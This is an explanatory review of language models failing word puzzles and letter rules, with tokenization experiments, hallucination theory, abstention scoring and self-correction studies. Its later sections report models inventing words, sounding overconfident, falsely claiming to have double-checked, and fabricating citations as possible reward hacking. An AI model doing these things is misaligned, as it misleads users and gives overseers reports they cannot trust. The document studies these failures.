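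The models succeeded about 71% of the time with one rule. With eight, they met each individual rule about 41% of the time but all eight in only 5.7% of tasks. Much of this drop occurs because the probabilities of meeting each rule multiply. For example, if a model meets each of eight rules with a probability of 0.9, and failures are independent, it meets all eight with a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Vasileva found that failures were close to independent, except where two rules depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

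GPT-5.5 did best. It met a single rule 98% of the time, and its rate of meeting every rule fell below half only when it was given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. A model's claim that a text meets "all the requirements" is therefore much less likely to be true than a claim that it meets a particular one.

The banned-letter rule is the most like a word puzzle. Across all models and numbers of rules, about half the texts followed it. Vasileva sorted the 5,267 failures by what the model had done. The table shows results for some of the models and the total for all 15.

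| Model | Failures | Tried, but used the letter | Refused, using the letter in the explanation | Restated the rule, using the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 443 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 56 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 3 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 |
| All 15 models | 5,267 | 4,022 | 989 | 210 |

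The remaining 46 failures arose from the way the scoring program handled capital letters.

About three quarters of the failures were genuine attempts that used the banned letter. About 71% of these slips fell within the first fifth of the text. Refusals made up another 19% of the failures, mostly from OpenAI's models. A scoring program counts a refusal that contains the banned letter as a failure, just like a botched essay, but a user who reads the refusal at least learns that the task is not done. Some refusals may have been correct, because the benchmark included 444 deliberately impossible tasks. Vasileva had screened the other tasks for contradictions.

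These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect letter record in the Spelling Bee study, but the tasks differ. A Spelling Bee answer is a list of separate words, so a model can test each one and drop any that fail. An essay needs common words to form its sentences, and many of them contain the banned letter.

### Where the strongest models stand

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is the newest model with a score on any of these benchmarks. It answered 88.8% of a set of Dutch word puzzles correctly, far more than the human participants did. None of the benchmarks has a published score for GPT-6, which came later, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

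The 200 Dutch puzzles come from *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, November 2026). Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession lead to "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for "lawyer". Each clue is vague on its own. The researchers gave each puzzle to every model six times, with the clues in different orders. An answer had to match an accepted word exactly.

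Two native speakers who tried all 200 puzzles scored 49.5% and 61.0%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, scored 59.2%, and the best model with freely downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored 39.3%. Sol's score fell to 69.9% when it answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, it solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that no human participant solved.

Memory may have contributed to these scores. The researchers adapted the clues from Dutch Wikipedia, which the models probably saw in training. A simple search program with access to the relevant Wikipedia descriptions found the right word for 69% of the puzzles. But the weaker models probably saw the same pages and still did badly, so exposure to the source is not enough to score well.

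Van Noord and Voors classified the answers that their scoring program marked wrong in one run of each model. The table compares Sol and its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna with the better of the two people who tried every puzzle.

| Type of answer | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits two of the three clues | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Fits one clue | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| A related form of the right word | 2 | 4 | 0 |
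| No answer | 7 | 17 | 47 |
| Correct, but missing from the answer key | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 47 | 79 |

Excluding blanks and answers that turned out to be correct, Sol gave 18 wrong words, 16 of which fitted one or two of the clues. Luna gave 27, of which 23 fitted one or two. Fietje 2, a much weaker Dutch model, often repeated words from the clues. The strong models' errors are harder to spot, because a reader who tests the answer against one clue may well find that it fits. "India" was a similar answer to Taylor's question.

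The person and the models also left blanks for different reasons. The person abstained on almost a quarter of the puzzles, leaving 47 lines empty because they had no good enough answer. Sol and Luna left blanks only when they ran out of tokens, and the researchers saw that by then the models had mostly been looping through the same candidates.

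## Experiments on what models know about the letters in words

Benchmark scores show how often models break a letter rule, but not why. Tokenization is a popular explanation, because a model receives words as tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them. Experiments support part of this explanation. Models learn a good deal about spelling, but they often fail to use that knowledge unless they write the letters out. Some wrong answers to word puzzles also have little to do with letters.

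### How byte-pair encoding splits a word

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by joining pieces of text that often occur together. It starts with 256 units, one for each possible byte, which in English text is usually a letter, space or punctuation mark. A program counts every pair of neighbouring units in a large collection of text and merges the most frequent pair into a new unit. If that pair is e and r, "er" becomes a unit, and later merges can build on it. The program repeats this tens of thousands of times and saves the merges in order. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and applies the saved merges in the same order.

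Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, show that the GPT-4 tokenizer splits the ten letters of "strawberry" into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", because its vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens has no entry for the bare word.

The tokenizer then replaces each of these three strings with an identifier, its number in the vocabulary, and the model receives only the identifiers. It uses each one to look up an embedding, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. The identifier for "berry" does not indicate that the token has two r's. To count the r's in "strawberry" directly, a model must have learned that the first token contains one, the second none and the third two, and it must then add them up.

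Even the largest models used to answer that "strawberry" has two r's. By November 2025 the leading models got it right, but Rabe and colleagues still got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini by using misspellings, made-up words and other variants. They selected these examples from a few attempts, so we can't infer a failure rate from them, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tried. They also published screenshots they consider evidence that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question itself. Such training would fit the fact that ChatGPT later got "strawberry" right but "cranberry" wrong.

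### How a model can learn letters it never receives

Some training text spells words out, as spelling lessons do, and so links the token for a word to the tokens for its letters. The tokenizer provides another clue by splitting the same word in different ways. Rabe and colleagues list 16 variants of "strawberry" with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, which together use 22 distinct tokens. After a single quotation mark, for example, the s joins the mark and leaves "tr", "aw" and "berry". Since this version appears in similar contexts to the one that starts with the token "str", a model could learn that "str" is an s followed by "tr". But the different splits also mean that the model has to learn the spelling of one word many times.

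Research on what models know about the letters in words goes back to two studies from 2022. Itzhak and Levy's *Models In a Spelling Bee* partly recovered the spelling of tokens from their embeddings. Kaushal and Mahowald's *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?* detected individual letters in the embeddings.

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tried to separate the sources of this knowledge. They trained a small language model on web text, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a token's embedding (the model's internal numbers for that token) to predict whether the token contains a particular letter. The probe scored 66.7% on their small model and 84.0% on GPT-J, a larger public model, compared with 50% for guessing.

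They then replaced every letter in the training text at random, so that it contained no real spelling. The probe still scored 58.2%, but it fell to 50.0% when whole words served as tokens. The merge rules therefore carry some information about letters. For example, if a tokenizer merges b and c before c and d, it may split "abcd" into "a" and "bcd". With the opposite priority, it may produce "ab" and "cd". The letters inside tokens thus affect which tokens appear side by side, and a model learns those patterns.

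English spelling provides further clues. In another experiment, Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces, which removed the effect of merge rules. The probe scored 50.1% on pieces that began a word and 80.3% on later pieces, because the letters before a later piece limit what can follow. Endings such as "-ed" and families of similar words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" contributed a few points. The study did not rule out word lists and spelling rules in the web text as a further source, and larger models may rely on a different mix of clues.

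### Spelling a token from the first letter to the last

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models with about 7 billion parameters each to spell single tokens of at least five letters. The prompt gave three examples, such as "hello" followed by its separate letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens perfectly, while Amber, the weakest of the four, spelled 58.9% perfectly. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell at later positions but stayed above 70% through the fifth letter.

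The researchers then used probes to find where this information appears. A language model passes its numbers through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. For three of the models, a probe on the embedding, which is the input to the first layer, identified the first letter more than 80% of the time but did progressively worse on later letters. For Amber, it did poorly even on the first letter. In the upper layers, probes identified letters at every position almost perfectly. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy jumped just before the halfway point of the stack.

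Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models reconstruct most of a token's spelling in the later layers. However, the embedding probe used only the token, whereas the layer probes used the model's state after it had received the preceding letters. The third letter of "token" is easier to predict after "t" and "o". In three of the four models, the jump came at the layer that drew most heavily on the original token, so the jump may partly mark the point where the model retrieves the spelling.

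### Counting letters and locating them

A model that can spell a word correctly may still answer questions about its letters incorrectly. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) built a benchmark from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. They asked seven models to count a given letter, count the different letters in a string, or give the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell out the string in their replies.

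On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time, located its first occurrence 43.6% of the time, and located its last 32.4% of the time. GPT-4o did best, scoring 89.5%, 64.7% and 63.1% on these tasks. All seven models are now old, so the scores are a better guide to the relative difficulty of the tasks than to how current products perform.

Uzan and Pinter then calculated the correlation between GPT-4o's accuracy and features of the string. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative one means accuracy fell as the feature increased.

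| Feature | Counting a letter | Locating its first occurrence | Locating its last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the string | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Correct answer (the count or position) | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Number of tokens | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | not applicable | −0.25 | −0.26 |

For counting, the number of tokens made almost no difference, but GPT-4o did worse when the letter occurred more often. For locating, the best predictor was the length of the token that contained the letter, and letters in longer tokens were harder to place. Even this correlation was weak, at −0.26, and accounted for about 7% of the variation in whether an answer was right. In some of the other models, the letter's position mattered more.

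Earlier studies disagreed about whether tokenization matters for such tasks. The near-zero correlation for counting does not rule out an effect, because the models received every string in CharBench as tokens. The benchmark can show whether one way of splitting a string is worse than another, but not how the same models would do if they received each letter separately.

### Adding the spelling to the embedding

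One way to test the explanation is to supply the missing letters. For each token t, Rabe and colleagues averaged the usual embedding with a second one computed from its spelling:

e_bee(t) = ½[e_tok(t) + e_chars(t)]

Here e_tok is the ordinary token embedding, and e_chars is a scaled sum of embeddings for the token's first 16 bytes, each marked with its position. The method is unrelated to the New York Times game. The researchers trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, one with the added spelling and one without.

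In the largest pair of models, with roughly 800 million parameters, the modified model counted a letter correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary model. It named the letter in a given position correctly 16.2% of the time, compared with 10.3%. Neither model reversed any word correctly. On the "strawberry" question, the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. The missing letters were therefore part of the problem, but the modified model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong.

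The modified models also predicted ordinary text slightly better, a gain that the researchers equate with about 8% less training computation. Correct spelling may account for only part of this gain, because the largest model kept about three quarters of the improvement in its prediction error when the researchers gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. They did not report letter-counting scores for that version.

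### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model uses no multi-letter tokens. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level and ordinary models of five sizes on about the same amount of text and tested them on CUTE, a 2024 benchmark of spelling and editing tasks. One question requires adding an "l" after every "t" in "little", which gives "litltlle". Average scores ranged from 99.2% to 99.9% for the byte-level models and from 69.9% to 80.8% for the ordinary ones.

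The byte-level models used more computation per word, which might explain some of the gap. A more direct test of tokenization compares the largest ordinary model's results on real words with its results on random strings such as "bdj". A tokenizer has few merges that apply to a random string, so it tends to split it into very short tokens, often single letters.

| Task | Ordinary model, real words | Ordinary model, random strings | Byte-level model, real words |
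|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Inserting letters | 31.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Deleting letters | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Swapping letters | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Substituting letters | 32.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |

The ordinary model could evidently make the edits, since it did so on random strings that were probably not in its training data. It failed on familiar words, whose letters were grouped into longer tokens. Part of the difference may come from length if the random strings were shorter than the words, but this result is still the strongest evidence that tokenization causes errors with letters.

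However, access to bytes is not enough without practice on letter tasks. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to read bytes and raised its CUTE score from 56.9% to 78.6%. Three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored 50.8% to 54.2%, less than the original Olmo 3. The converted model's training included exercises like those in CUTE, but it still beat a version of Olmo 3 trained on the same exercises. Wang and colleagues' models had also practised such tasks, which helps to explain their near-perfect scores.

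A larger conversion had more modest results. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B, a current Chinese model, without training aimed at the benchmarks. When the models answered without reasoning first, the CUTE average rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose from 37.2% to 71.2% at substituting letters in English words, but only from 11.0% to 22.5% at swapping them. The converted model produced text at about a quarter of the original's speed, which is one reason developers have kept larger tokens.

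### Counting is difficult even when the items are visible

Zhang and colleagues also asked both versions to count, locate and reverse characters in Chinese text. Most of the original model's Chinese tokens are single characters, so it often receives the characters separately. Without a reasoning trace, it still scored only 6% to 23% on the four tasks, and the byte-level version scored 25% to 37%. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) finds that models also miscount repeated tokens, a task in which tokenization hides no letters. It attributes the failure to how information travels through the model to the output.

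Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a similar argument about letters. They asked 12 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly split among 1, 2 and 3, and the models had to answer in a single token. Most models did little better than guessing, and several nearly always answered 1. Yet for most layers, a probe at the last token of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time, including for words the model got wrong.

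Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right answer and then suppress it in their last layers. The probes can't show that the models compute the right answer, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each letter on thousands of labelled words, whereas the model had to work out which letter the question was about. The evidence of suppression comes mainly from questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must come out ahead by the last layer whether or not the right one was suppressed. The results do show that a model can contain information about letters that doesn't reach its answer.

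### Why writing the letters out helps

The original Qwen3.8-27B spelled every CUTE word correctly without reasoning, but could swap letters in only 11.0% of them. Writing the letters out makes the harder task more like spelling. When a model writes "s t r a w b e r r y", each letter becomes a separate token that the model can refer back to at every later step. To count letters, it can then write a running total, adding one at a time instead of producing the whole count at once.

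*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested the effect of separate letters alone by feeding Llama 3.1 8B words letter by letter, without changing the model. The model became better at counting letters. A reasoning trace provides both the separate letters and the running total. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reasoning nearly closed the gap between the original model and the byte-level version on CUTE, raising their averages to 89.4% and 91.2%. On the Chinese counting, locating and reversing tasks, the original scored 59% to 96% with reasoning, and the byte-level version scored 93% to 100%.

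In Taylor's puzzle, spelling out the word as "i n d i a" would have made the final a visible. This method fails if the model misspells the word or miscounts the letters. In Husk's recording, ChatGPT spelled out "seventeen" before it counted three e's, so hidden letters don't explain that mistake well.

### Wrong answers that tokenization does not explain

Tokenization can explain why a model miscounts the r's in a word or overlooks its last letter, but it is a much weaker explanation for why models make up words such as "imagi" or "taddit", which follow their puzzles' letter rules.

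Tokenization may still contribute to fabricated words in another way. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) reports that models that read single characters easily told real words from invented ones, while models with larger tokens struggled. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers measured how unexpected each string was within a sentence. Puzzle answers usually stand alone, so the first result may be more relevant to word games, but the test did not ask models to produce words.

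Tuck and Verma's results already suggested that hidden letters alone do not explain why models leave out common words such as "data" and "loll" in Spelling Bee. The spelling experiments test whether a model knows the letters in a given word, but Spelling Bee requires it to search for words that fit given letters. A model might spell "data" correctly when given the word and still not find it in that search. CUTE does not test this kind of search, so the byte-level models' high scores do not show that they would find more words.

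## The theory of why models guess and sound certain

When a model cannot find a word for a puzzle, it often offers a wrong or made-up one instead of admitting it, and tokenization does not explain why. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an influential explanation. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and argues that the first stage of training makes some hallucinations unavoidable and that common tests then reward models for guessing. This argument explains wrong answers better than it explains a confident tone or a claim to have double-checked.

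### Errors that remain even with perfect training data

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which developers turn into a chatbot through further stages known as post-training.

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none. They compare generating a statement with judging one. In the judging task, half of the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities act as the judge, and a statement passes if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

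err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is how often the model generates an error, err_judge is how often it misjudges a statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that passes and the share of the training text that passes. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If errors also far outnumber valid statements, the model must generate errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

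Birthdays are the standard example, because a person's birthday could be any of 365 dates and other people's birthdays give no clue to it. A base model's error rate on arbitrary facts like these should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times.

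Words fall between learnable patterns and arbitrary facts. English spelling is regular enough for a model to learn, which would explain why fabricated words look plausible. But spelling patterns aren't enough to determine that English has "adit" and lacks "taddit", so the existence of a particular rare word is closer to an arbitrary fact. In this theory, mistakes about letters occur for a different reason, which is that the model is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of D's in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, while the reasoning model R1 counted letters reliably.

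The theorem counts only false statements, so it does not cover omissions such as "data" in Spelling Bee. In the earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a fact is anything that the source of the training text could contain, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version lets researchers decide what counts as an error, but still assumes that the training text has none.

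The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of its training text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer, which seems to include abstaining, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as valid.

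### Why tests reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors. Word-puzzle benchmarks can have the same bias. The Dutch study, for example, counted a blank answer as wrong.

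The Nature version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it was wrong almost four times as often.

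### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

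Suppose a model's candidate answer to a word puzzle has a 30% chance of being right. With no penalty for wrong answers, answering has an expected score of 0.3, which is more than the 0 for abstaining. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. The table also includes two other thresholds and a stronger candidate.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, 30% chance | Expected score, 80% chance |
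|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, and the Nature version uses 3. At that penalty, GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results above would score about −0.46 points per question and o4-mini's about −2.10, which reverses their ranking. Both would have scored better by never answering, although neither had been told about a penalty.

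### Do models follow the rule when a test states it?

Kalai and colleagues put the rule in the prompt for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero.

The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated and a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern. This supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile, but the researchers did not train any model under the new rule.

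*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports less encouraging results for smaller models. Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
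|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. On about 40% of questions, one model made decisions that were inconsistent with fixed beliefs, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

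Moon then gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Poor self-knowledge therefore cannot be the only problem, although some models were also influenced by their own assessment of the candidate. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 but still barely changed how often it abstained on its own answers.

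Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first single model to learn to behave differently at different stated thresholds. Its method varies the threshold on a schedule during training, because the model learned little about how thresholds differ from the size of the penalty alone. Moon had mixed results with a simpler method. One trained model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 and 31% at the stricter 0.5, the reverse of what the rule requires. It also largely stopped abstaining when asked to reply in a few words.

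### Objections to the guessing argument

Guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score as a matter of arithmetic, but it takes evidence to establish whether this incentive is what makes chatbots guess. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, lists the idea that rewards favour answering as one of five hypotheses. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random and then measure hallucination, useful answers and unnecessary abstention on the same questions.

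GPT-5-mini is a counterexample to a strong form of the argument, in which accuracy tests fully determine how developers train models. OpenAI released it even though it abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for a five-letter word does not say how much worse a fabricated word would be than no word. Learning to obey a stated penalty would not by itself teach a model what to do in that conversation. The reply is that stating the penalty at least makes a test fair, because the model no longer has to guess how it will be scored.

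### Why puzzles invite near misses

A puzzle answer has to satisfy every condition at once, but a model writes from left to right. If a word takes several tokens, the model may choose a first token that can't be completed into a word that fits. If the word is a single token, the model must choose the first and last letters in the same step. Either way, it can easily produce a familiar word that meets one condition and fails another, as "India" did in Taylor's puzzle.

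Writing direction cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues observe that people also produce one word at a time, and that next-word probabilities can represent any distribution over whole texts. A model with perfect probabilities would never choose a first token that cannot lead to a correct answer. Computing those probabilities is difficult because the model must account for how the word could end before it starts writing. A reasoning trace makes this easier because the first word the model writes need not be its answer. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and one way to test it is to compare puzzles that fix a word's first letter with similar puzzles that fix its last.

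Finding a word is also harder than testing one. In the Wordle pattern with e as the second letter and l as the fourth, the other three letters can be anything, so 26³ = 17,576 strings fit. The program that GPT-4 wrote found 48 words, or about one string in 366. Testing a candidate takes two letter comparisons and a dictionary lookup. A program with a word list can search easily by testing every entry, but a model without a list has to recall candidates, and the most familiar ones may not fit.

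This is why R1 could usually recognise the right answer to a puzzle it had failed to solve. It also suggests that a model could avoid many wrong answers by testing its candidates and abstaining if they all fail. Checking a candidate's letters is easier than checking that it is a real word, because without a dictionary the model has to judge a candidate like "imagi" from the same memory that produced it.

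### Calibration and tone

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model states 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and 35 are correct, it is well calibrated on those answers. DeVilling (2025) uses this example in *The Polite Liar* to show that calibration differs from tone. The model could word all 50 answers as "The answer is X", and a reader who saw only that wording would have no warning about the 15 errors.

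A well-calibrated model can still give bad answers. For example, a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Researchers measure calibration using either the confidence a model states in words or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

Post-training can damage the second kind. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred outputs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, co-author Vempala (2025) blamed post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

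Moon's results suggest that training a model on preferences between replies may also make it overconfident. In all four model families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose with this training, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Adjusting all the probabilities by a single factor removed most of the difference, so the models had not lost much information about which answers were likely to be right. However, the study compared successive stages of existing models, so other differences between the stages could have contributed.

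Calibration figures for word puzzles are scarce, but Moon also measured the confidence models stated in words on the short factual questions. When forced to answer, the models were right on only 35% to 61% of these questions, yet they almost always stated close to the maximum confidence. Their stated confidence also had little to do with whether they answered, since they did so only about 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below.

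Moon tried to train one of the models to state more accurate confidence. Two of the three resulting versions stated 29% confidence for about 99% of answers. This brought average confidence closer to average accuracy, but it could not have helped a user tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Where "I double-checked" could come from

A right-or-wrong test does not reward a model for claiming to have checked its answer, because the grader only compares the answer with the key. The guessing argument therefore explains why a model might offer "imagi" but not why it would add that it had verified the word.

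Training on human text is one possible source of false claims of checking. People often write "I looked it up" after looking something up, but the training text usually contains only that sentence and the answer, not the lookup itself. A model could learn where such sentences belong without learning to check first.

Training on human approval could then make false claims of checking more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that this second model scores highly. A rater who cannot see whether a check took place might prefer the reply that mentions one. If so, training would reward the model for saying it had checked, whether or not it had.

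DeVilling argues more broadly that raters prefer fluent, complete and confident replies and mark down those that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound as if they know. DeVilling attributes this confidence to indifference to truth rather than deception, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit.

Most of *The Polite Liar* is philosophical argument. Its original evidence is a few short examples from unnamed models, such as a chatbot that gave the current time in Tokyo and admitted only when challenged that it had no access to a clock. Its measurements come from other studies. In one, evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to medical questions over physicians', but nobody separately assessed accuracy. That study doesn't show that a confident tone caused the preference.

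DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence on the reward is also too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which human feedback reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites better evidence that raters prefer replies that agree with them, though this is more relevant to sycophancy than to claims of checking.

The closest experiment is on fabricated citations. Like claims of checking, they make an answer look well supported, and readers seldom verify them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Part of this gap may arise because base models cite less and so have fewer chances to fabricate a citation.

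The more informative comparison changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model based only on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A careless grader could thus reward fabrication, although no developer had used this preference model in training.

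Naboulsi's verdict on whether such rewards cause fake citations is "possibly, but not proven". Fabrication did not increase most where the theory predicted, and the models may have been following the instruction to provide citations. A study of verification claims would face the same ambiguity, because a chatbot that writes "I double-checked" after a user asks it to double-check may also just be complying. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a reward for such wording, and compare the models' claims with logs of their actual checks.

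## Experiments on whether written checking corrects answers

Researchers can compare a model's answer before and after it writes out a check. Most written checks leave the answer unchanged, whether or not it is right. Some replace a wrong answer with a right one, especially while the model is still working towards its first answer and on tasks with rules that are easy to test.

### Asking a model to review a finished answer

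The simplest experiment is to ask a model a question, tell it to review its answer, and then ask the question again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment on school maths problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The models could not reliably judge their own reasoning, and being asked to look for problems may have led them to change correct answers.

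Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some had used the answer key to decide when to stop. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% under this method because the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Another reported gain, in a writing task with set constraints, came from a review prompt that explained the task better than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and a review lowered the score to 75.1.

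Newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a second look at their answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to each variable to make a formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to test. Other tasks were word games, in which the model could reconsider each move before making it. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the second look. In Wordle and Hangman, wins with fewer wrong guesses score higher.

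| Model | SAT | Wordle | Hangman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 1.8 → 0.3 | 34.2 → 35.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 30.7 → 36.5 | 42.9 → 43.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 3.9 → 6.0 | 42.5 → 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 8.8 → 27.5 | 46.7 → 48.8 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the games) | 97.0 → 100 | 42.3 → 43.7 | 55.8 → 58.3 |

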